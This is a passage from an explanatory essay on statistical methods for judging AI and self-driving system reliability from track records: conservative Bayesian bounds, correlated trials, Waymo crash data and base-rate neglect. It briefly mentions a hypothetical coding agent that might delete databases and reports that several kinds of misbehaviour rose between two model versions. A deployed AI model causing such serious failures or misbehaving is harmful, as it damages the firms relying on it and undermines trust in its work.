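The whole record counts towards the bound only if the system stayed the same throughout. If the supplier replaced the model after task 1,500, the current agent performed only 500 of the tasks, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues point out that a serious failure can also end a record, because the developer will probably redesign the system and make the earlier data obsolete.

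Conditions must also stay the same. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs a system gets in use its *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability relative to such a profile. A log of mostly small bug fixes is poor evidence of reliability on database migrations. Salako and Muhammad deal with this by labelling each decision in a log with the software version and the conditions, then counting only the decisions in one slice, such as dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds. A narrower slice is more relevant to the decision but contains fewer trials, which loosens the bound.

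Somebody must notice every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious failures, the bound doubles to 0.3%.

The firm must count exposure correctly. Salako and Muhammad treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it. A coding agent's log might record every retry as a separate task, or include work in which the agent could not have done serious damage. If only 400 of the 2,000 tasks gave the agent access to live systems, the bound for that kind of task is 0.75%.

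Finally, the trials must be independent, meaning that one outcome does not affect the chance of another. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to language models that start each task in a new session, because an agent with memory or tools can carry the effects of one task into the next.

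### When trials are correlated

Correlation usually means a log contains less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. If the firm's 2,000 tasks were really 100 batches of 20 nearly identical jobs, and the agent either succeeded or failed at every job in a batch, the log would contain only 100 independent trials. The bound would then be 3%, twenty times higher.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a long record without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure follows another failure. The two are equal if trials are independent, and failures come in clusters if the second is higher. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, but has some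 doubt that the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises at first and then falls.

A simplified version of the coding agent example shows how this can happen. Suppose the firm thinks its agent has a 50% chance of being sound, with one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, and a 45% chance of being flawed, with one in 1,000 and failures independent of each other. The remaining 5% is the chance that the agent is flawed but its outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that it either succeeds on every task in the log or fails on every one. Such an agent has a 99.9% chance of a clean log, however long the log is.

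| Clean tasks | Sound | Flawed, independent | Flawed, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| 300,000 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

At first, tasks without failures are evidence that the agent is not the ordinary flawed one. But even a sound agent should fail about three times in 300,000 tasks, and has only a 5% chance of never failing. After that many tasks, a log with no failures is better explained by something that hides or prevents failures throughout the log.

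If one of the 300,000 tasks had failed, the firm could instead be almost certain that its agent was sound, because a perfectly correlated agent can't produce both successes and failures, and an independently flawed one would have failed about 300 times. Salako and Zhao therefore conclude that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but Salako and Zhao give realistic causes of similar effects. The test cases may all happen to be easy, or the method of generating them may systematically miss the inputs that cause failure. The procedure for spotting failures may also be broken. The firm could test that procedure by planting a few harmful changes in the agent's work and seeing whether engineers catch them.

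Failures in a short record still usually lower confidence in the system, and Salako and Zhao found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. Confidence also doesn't have to fall as a clean record grows. If the system might have no faults, as is conceivable for a simple reactor shutdown program, then being faultless remains a good explanation for even a very long clean record. Salako and Zhao don't think self-driving software could be faultless, and a coding agent probably couldn't be either.

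A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% upper bound of 4.7 failures in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to one failure in ten, about 2,000 times higher. It rises so much because Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the most pessimistic conclusion that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. An assessor who wants a guarantee has to take the higher bound into account, though it isn't a realistic estimate of the failure rate.

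### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even a perfect record would take too long to collect. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, they would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to show this. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

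In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot show that software has reached very high reliability. The testing would take too long, and there are few ways to shorten it. A simulator can run faster than real time, but someone must show that it reproduces the rare conditions that matter. A developer could combine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. They would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but they may share the same mistakes. Measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the pair as a single system.

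The software may well be that reliable, and engineers may have good reasons to think so, but those reasons have to come mostly from evidence other than its track record. The limit also depends on the stakes. The hypothetical firm can test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 within a year. If the agent could cause a $200 million disaster, the break-even rate would be 1 in 100 million tasks. To test for that rate, the firm would need 300 million tasks without a failure, which would take 6,000 years at its current pace.

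### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

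Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them much sooner:

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

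The estimates in the second row take so many miles because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks slowly as the count grows. An estimate within 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The mileage in the last row would give a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles to prove it from its death rate.

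*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism matters for cars much safer than human drivers, but it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because the zero-failure formula doesn't use the bell curve. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, the simpler of RAND's two comparison formulas, which gives an even chance of showing that the car is safer, requires about 78 million miles. That cannot be right, since even a perfect car would need 275 million. With exact counts, such a car would have about an 87% chance of being shown to be at least as safe as human drivers in 578 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

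### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has now covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 per million miles for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone would vary Waymo's rate only between about 0.6 and 0.8.

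The main uncertainty is in the human figure. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Because crash rates vary by location, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo then raises the figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

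Both sides of the comparison must also count the same thing. Waymo counts the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, and the total mileage includes the miles of both. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This rule can exclude a crash that a Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane in October 2025. Nothing touched the Waymo, but an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

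Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software, so it reflects their average performance. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate the record, and it did add about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities in it gets much snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, then compared those with actual police reports. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's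 summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The analysis is independent, but the mileage and the crash reports come from Waymo.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for their period. Since then, Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes within the 271.3 million miles. The earlier one, in San Francisco, was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, it happened on 19 January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light.

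The other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn right when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road, and Understanding AI reports that he landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

The June data do not include a third death, which happened later and outside the five areas they cover. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that in August an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles an hour. The police said nobody was at fault.

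Waymo's rule is to count crashes regardless of fault, so the San Francisco and Tempe deaths are included. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, below RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths. But the 95% upper bound is 6.3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the benchmark. The record is therefore compatible with Waymo being either much safer than human drivers on this measure or considerably worse. The comparison is also rough because RAND's figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways.

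Leaving out both deaths because other drivers hit the Waymos would be fair only if the same kind of crash were also left out for human drivers. The bound would then fall to 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the current benchmark, but the benchmark would fall too.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality rate because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At human rates, 271.3 million miles should produce about 1,020 injury crashes but only about three deaths. If Waymo has no more fatal crashes, it will need a total of about 578 million miles to bring the upper bound on its fatality rate down to RAND's benchmark. At its recent pace, that would take roughly another 18 months. One more fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 711 million miles.

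Less severe crashes provide some evidence about deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of an expected 58. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo probably reduces deaths too, but we can't tell from these results by how much, because the mix of crashes has changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end ones fell by only 48%, so the usual ratio of deaths to injuries may no longer apply.

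The same problem arises with the coding agent. The firm could use its 2,000 tasks to measure how often the agent writes code that fails a test, but it would need some reason to think that an agent that makes few small mistakes also rarely deletes databases.

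## Combining prior confidence with a record

The rule of three does not use anything a firm knew about its agent before the first task, and the flat prior behind Laplace's rule misrepresents what the firm knew. To use that knowledge, the firm has to express it as a prior. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on how the firm does this.

### Why the prior matters most when failures are few

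Laplace's rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the log. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half of each. After 2,000 tasks without a failure, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected failure rate about half that of Laplace's rule, because the only failures counted are imaginary. If 30 of those tasks had failed, the two estimates would differ by less than 2%.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found the same pattern with language models that read hazard statements from a regulator's pages on chemicals. They calculated each model's expected failure rate under a set of priors. On chemicals with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, and the estimates ranged from 0.03% to 2.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70 runs, and the estimates ranged only from 42.3% to 43.7%. The 70 runs covered only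 seven chemicals, ten times each, so the true uncertainty is larger than either range suggests.

People often choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a complete prior chosen this way adds assumptions its user can't justify, which can be dangerous when there are almost no failures in the record to correct them.

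Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a flat prior can reduce the number of failure-free uses an assessor needs. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a system's next 46 uses will all succeed. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free uses are enough. The flat prior implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a one in a million chance that it is below one in a million. An assessor who accepts those two probabilities, but has no view about how the probability is spread within each range, could need 46,861 failure-free uses. The flat prior's assumption about that spread can therefore take the place of about 42,000 observed successes.

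### The least confidence that the evidence allows

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using only the beliefs that an assessor can defend. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe the procedure in steps that come to this:

1. Choose the claim to test, such as "the failure rate is no higher than *p*".
2. Write down how probable the record is for any given failure rate *x*. For *n* clean trials, this is (1 − *x*)ⁿ.
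3. State the beliefs that the earlier evidence supports. In the simplest case there is only one, a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a goal ε, which is stricter than *p*.
4. Consider every prior that fits those beliefs.
5. Find the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

Infinitely many priors fit a single statement about θ and ε, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst one has only two points. If the system met its goal, a clean record is least impressive when the system only just met it, so all of θ goes at ε. If it missed, a clean record is easiest to explain when the system is only slightly worse than *p*, so the remaining 1 − θ goes just above *p*. Nothing goes between ε and *p*, because a system there would still satisfy the claim. Bayes' rule then gives:

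lowest confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the firm's coding agent, ε is one serious failure in 100,000 tasks and *p*, the break-even rate, is one in 10,000. If the firm starts 50% confident that the agent meets the goal, 2,000 clean tasks guarantee only 54% confidence that it is no worse than break-even. The calculation with two hypotheses gave 88% from the same starting confidence and log. That result depended on the assumption that any unsound agent would fail once in 1,000 tasks, and 2,000 clean tasks are fairly good evidence against an agent that bad but hardly any evidence against one that only just misses break-even.

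### Matching human drivers

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the question that RAND answered with 275 million miles, again with a target of 95% confidence. They set *p* to the human fatality rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε to a rate 100 times lower.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A clean record of *n* miles multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about *e* to the power *n*(*p* − ε). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. If θ is 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. An assessor who starts at about 49% needs the same distance that RAND calculated.

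The comparatively low figure of 69 million requires 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system, perhaps one that only brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers could verify without understanding the machine learning in the rest of the car. A starting value for θ would be the share of similarly verified systems that turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Zhao and colleagues don't show that 90% confidence is justified for any actual car.

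Under the conservative method, a clean record also can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the record gets. Suppose the company wanted to claim that its car is 200 times safer than human drivers. The assessor has said only that the car is probably at least 100 times safer, so it could be exactly 100 times safer. In the worst case, then, the stricter claim starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. By contrast, the bound from the rule of three keeps falling as the miles accumulate. To support the stricter claim, the assessor would have to justify another belief, such as some confidence that the car is 1,000 times safer.

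A single death greatly increases the mileage required. The calculation must now include a floor, the lowest fatality rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre on a motorway. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the worst case for a car that met its goal is a fatality rate at the floor, rather than one that only just meets the goal. A death is almost impossible at the floor, so it is powerful evidence that the car missed its goal. With θ at 0.9, their formula gives a total of about 1.56 billion miles, 22 times the figure for a clean record. By the frequentist method, one death raises the requirement only from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

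Much of that increase comes from the floor. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles, and without a floor, no distance would be enough. The floor also has to suit the kind of death in the record. One death in 10¹⁵ miles might be defensible for deaths caused by a car's own faults, but Waymo's count includes people who died after other drivers hit its cars, and better software can't make those deaths nearly impossible.

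### The worst case depends on the question

Zhao and colleagues show that finding the most pessimistic prior once and using it for every question can produce optimistic answers, because the worst prior for one question may be mild for another.

With the coding agent, for example, the firm's costs depend on the average failure rate it should expect, and confidence that the agent beats break-even doesn't determine that average. If the firm starts at 50% and reuses the prior that gave 54% confidence, it would expect 0.5 serious failures per 10,000 tasks and drop the review. But that prior assumes that a bad agent is only just worse than break-even, which makes the agent hard to detect but fairly cheap to keep. Of the priors that start at 50%, the one with the highest expected failure rate puts a bad agent at about one failure in 1,500 tasks. Such an agent would be expensive, yet it would fairly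 often get through 2,000 tasks without a failure. The expected rate is then 1.5 per 10,000, and the firm should keep reviewing.

| Prior confidence θ that the agent meets the goal | Lowest confidence that it is no worse than break-even, after 2,000 clean tasks | Highest expected serious failures per 10,000 tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.6 | 57,000 |
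| 50% | 54% | 1.5 | 33,000 |
| 86% | 88% | 0.4 | 12,500 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.3 | 8,300 |

The 86% row uses the firm's pre-deployment confidence in its small safety case. Neither the safety case nor the 2,000 clean tasks could justify dropping review on its own. Together they bring the expected rate down to at most 0.4 per 10,000, so the firm would save money by dropping review.

That conclusion depends on the same assumptions about the log as the rule of three does. The 86% must also come from evidence other than the 2,000 tasks. If the firm became confident in its safeguards partly because nothing had gone wrong so far, it would be counting the same tasks twice.

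### Carrying a record over to a new version or city

Developers update AI systems often, and it is unclear how much a track record from before an update shows about the updated system. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes only occasionally ruin a system.

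Zhao and colleagues offer a middle way. The assessor adds one more belief, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation works for one version of a car that moves to a new city. The worst prior now has three points, each a pair of failure rates for the old version and the new. Suppose θ is 90% for the old version, which has driven 69 million miles without a death. The table gives the probability of each pair before and after that record:

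| Worst-case possibility | If φ is 99% | If φ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions exactly at the goal | 89%, then 94% | 70%, then 74% |
| Both slightly worse than human drivers | 10%, then 5% | 10%, then 5% |
| Old version nearly perfect, new one slightly worse than human drivers | 1%, then 1% | 20%, then 21% |

With φ at 99%, the old record is almost enough, and the new version needs only about 19 million clean miles to reach 95%. With φ at 80%, it needs about 170 million (an exact calculation from the formula gives 177 million). Zhao and colleagues at one point describe the claim as "100 times safer than humans", but the bound they use is parity with human drivers.

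The 170 million figure looks paradoxical. An assessor who threw away the old record and started with 90% confidence in the new version would need only 69 million miles, so an extra 69 million clean miles and a favourable comparison seem to make the task harder.

The two calculations start from different beliefs about the new version. Starting afresh assumes 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal. The transfer calculation assumes 90% confidence that the old version meets it and 80% confidence that the new one is no worse, which together guarantee only 70% confidence that the new one meets the goal. Starting from 70% with no old record, the new version would need about 194 million clean miles. The old record therefore does help, but it saves only about 17 million miles. With φ at 99%, it saves about 60 million.

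A longer record for the old version wouldn't help much either. Its clean miles are not evidence against the possibility that it was superb and the new version isn't. With φ at 80%, no number of old miles brings the requirement below about 160 million. Beyond roughly 360 million old miles, the requirement starts to rise, because the record makes it increasingly likely that the old version was exceptional, which is no evidence that the new one is good.

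An assessor who has direct evidence about the new situation should therefore use it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the new setting its own θ as well as φ, which removes the source of the paradox. They also suggest where φ might come from, using the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Hazardous combinations of conditions fall from 14% of what the car encounters to 9%. This drop is a reason to think summer is no worse, but someone still has to decide whether it justifies a φ of 80% or 99%. Their method assumes the car itself stays the same, and they leave software updates for later work.

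*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using a firm's beliefs about an old version as the prior for a new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the firm thought the old agent was equally likely to have a serious failure once in 100,000 tasks or once in 1,000, and an update improves the worse rate to once in 5,000. After 10,000 clean tasks, the old prior gives an expected rate of 0.1 serious failures per 10,000, but the correct figure for the updated agent is 0.35. The correct figure is higher because a clean record of that length is much weaker evidence against a failure rate of one in 5,000 than against one in 1,000.

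Littlewood and colleagues also show that a small doubt can dominate the estimate when nothing limits how bad the new system could be. If the old system fails once in 100,000 uses and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate before any testing is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the new system is worse, because it might then fail every time.

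A high φ is sometimes justified. Salako and colleagues discuss a new version that adds an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The monitor can stop some failures and should seldom cause any, so there is good reason to believe the new version is no worse, whatever the old failure rate was. A repaired fault is weaker evidence, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. In that case, φ should reflect how often this has happened in similar cases.

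A high φ is harder to justify on either ground for a retrained language model. Five of the six kinds of misbehaviour in the earlier table of OpenAI's forecasts were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. Those six are only a selection, and most are not serious failures, but it is difficult to see how a developer with that history could justify a φ of 99% for a particular failure without evidence specific to that failure.

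### Credibility weighting

Insurers faced a similar problem long before AI. A customer with three years and no claims has a loss rate of zero so far, but no insurer would offer free cover. Actuaries use *credibility weighting*, which mixes the customer's own record with the average of a larger group:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × group rate, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the exposure and *k* is a constant, not a number of failures. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) defines *k* as the ratio of the variance within each risk to the variance between risks. A short record gets little weight if outcomes are noisy and the members of the group are much alike, because *k* is then large. If the members differ widely, *k* is small and the record soon outweighs the group rate. The two get equal weight when *n* equals *k*. Laplace's rule is a special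 case, with *k* equal to 2 and a group failure rate of 50%.

Suppose that five of the firm's ten earlier agents failed seriously once in 1,000 tasks and the other five once in 100,000. The group average is 5.05 failures per 10,000 tasks. The variance within an agent, which is the chance variation in whether a single task fails, averages about 0.000504. The variance between agents is about 0.000000245, so *k* is about 2,060. After 2,000 clean tasks, *Z* is 0.49 and the estimate is:

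0.49 × 0 + 0.51 × 5.05 = 2.6 serious failures per 10,000 tasks

The full Bayesian calculation gave 1.3. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) explains that Hans Bühlmann proposed the formula in 1967 as the best straight-line approximation to a Bayesian calculation that is often too hard to do exactly. The approximation works well when agents vary smoothly, but it does badly here because the agents come in two sharply different kinds, and a clean record is stronger evidence of which kind an agent is than the formula allows. Both estimates are above break-even, so the firm would make the same decision either way.

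Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tried the method on 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The counts include every reported crash, whoever was at fault, so the rates are much higher than those for injuries. The weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles:

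| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's high rate is pulled most of the way to the average because it is based on few miles. That is sensible if Austin was unlucky, but it would hide a real problem if Waymo's cars do drive worse there. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) describes a related weakness in data from 96 US insurers. The formula pulls small companies towards an average that mostly reflects large ones, whose business may be different. A firm with unusual work could have the same problem if it based its estimate on a failure rate from an AI supplier's biggest customers.

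For a new city, *n* is zero, so the basic formula returns the group average. Jang tries to improve on this by borrowing more from cities with similar roads, traffic and pedestrians. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, measuring similarity did no better than treating all cities alike. Jang estimates that detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities. The median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities, so an insurer would be unwise to set prices by them.

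### What AI developers can supply

Credibility weighting needs less judgement than the conservative method but more data. It requires failure counts and exposure, recorded in the same way, for many comparable systems or customers. A large AI supplier could collect these from its customers if they agreed to report failures, but a single firm with ten earlier agents can barely estimate *k*. Outsiders have even less data. Jang had to estimate Waymo's mileage in each city from the company's published totals, and the crash reports distinguished only three software versions, one of which accounted for about 99% of the records, so they were far too coarse to follow individual updates.

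Conservative Bayesian inference can work with a single system, and any developer that keeps good logs can supply *n* and the number of failures. The goal ε is a choice, but θ is difficult to estimate. Salako and Muhammad recommend formally interviewing experts, who would look at the test results, the development process and experience with comparable systems before giving a probability. If several values seem defensible, they advise checking whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. For the coding agent it does, since a θ of 50% means keeping the review and 86% means dropping it.

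A developer can probably justify a high θ more easily for the safeguards around a model than for the model itself. Engineers can use ordinary methods with a long history to check whether an agent holds a password for the live database or whether backups restore properly. There is no comparable history of language models that passed a given set of tests and then ran for years without a serious failure. When the safeguards wouldn't prevent a failure, as with subtly wrong code that passes every check, θ has to be based on the model and should usually be lower.

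Some recent methods need inputs closer to what AI teams already have. Tunctürk and colleagues use test results for each agent, a usage log or a stated guess about the mix of work, and the rule for combining the agents' answers. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate prior and record for each situation a component may meet, such as rain at night, then weight the results by how often each situation occurs. When they tried this on pedestrian-detection software, it showed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had hidden. The firm could do the same by type of task. If only 400 of its 2,000 tasks gave the agent access to live systems, those 400 would raise the firm's confidence about live work from 50% to just 51%.

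The logs also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that this makes no difference while a record is clean, but matters a lot after one failure. Suppose a car's safety monitor misses a danger. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed somehow can regain the lost confidence after enough clean decisions. An assessor who knows that it missed a danger, but whose prior beliefs concern only the total failure rate, can't rule out that a monitor meeting its goal would never fail in that way. So under conservative assumptions, this second assessor can never regain confidence. The less detailed log therefore supports a claim that the full facts would not. A developer can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure separately, but only if someone has recorded the kinds.

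## How neglecting base rates distorts both judgements

Bayes' rule weights a prior and a record correctly, but people who judge by intuition often don't. *Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is when there is also evidence about the particular case. Before deployment, a good test result can lead people to discount the fact that many similar systems failed. They can make the same mistake when interpreting alarms and incident reports after deployment.

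### The original experiments

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

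The numbers of engineers and lawyers should have made a large difference to the answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given description belongs to an engineer are 5.44 times as high when there are 70 engineers as when there are 30. If 50% is the right answer with 30 engineers, the right answer with 70 is about 84%. The average answers were 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70.

One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession. The median answer was 50% in both groups, although the right answers were 30% and 70%. When people had no description, they answered 30% and 70%. They evidently understood the base rate but ignored it when given even an uninformative description.

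Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by how well a case fits a stereotype. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., who is orderly, dull and not very sociable. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, but a separate group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students also expected predictions from such sketches to be right only 23% of the time, which was a good reason to rely more on the base rate.

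The same error appears in a problem without stereotypes, so they can't be the whole explanation. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) discusses a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The witness would correctly report a green cab in 12% of cases (0.15 × 0.8) and mistake a blue cab for a green one in 17% (0.85 × 0.2). The probability that the cab was green is therefore 12/29, or 41%. Across three studies with 147 people, the median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy.

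In the journal version of the report, Bar-Hillel (1980) argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant dominate their judgement. The witness's testimony seems more relevant than the share of green cabs because it is about this particular cab. Bar-Hillel tested the idea by keeping the numbers and changing the story. One of two motors in a pumping station had caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%, and a device that was right four times out of five identified the second as the cause of a new breakdown. Here the base rate seems to describe the motors themselves, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. However, the median was 60% across seven problems designed to make the base rate and the specific evidence seem equally relevant, so changing the story only partly removed the error.

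If Bar-Hillel is right, people will usually give less weight to "half the coding agents we tried were flawed" than to "this agent passed its tests", because the first sounds like a fact about other agents. They might take the base rate more seriously if they also knew why the earlier agents were flawed and that the new one runs on the same model.

### How strong is the effect?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argues that psychologists have overstated how much people neglect base rates. Koehler interprets the experiments as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned the rates from experience or can think of them as frequencies. Even in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the five-point difference between the groups was statistically significant. An engineer who has personally cleaned up after five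 bad agents may therefore need no reminder of the base rate, unlike a manager who has only read it in a report.

Koehler also objects that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, so ignoring one isn't always a mistake. The 30% figure applies to Dick only if somebody really picked his description at random. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) treat this condition as crucial to how people understand the problem. A firm doesn't pick its next coding agent at random from all the agents ever made, so a base rate for all agents may not apply to the one it picks.

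A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), found Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated. Later evidence supports that verdict. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested people on a much wider range of problems than the usual ones about rare diseases and accurate tests. They found neglect across that range, but people fell into two groups, one that ignored base rates almost entirely and one that took almost full account of them, so the average answer may describe very few people.

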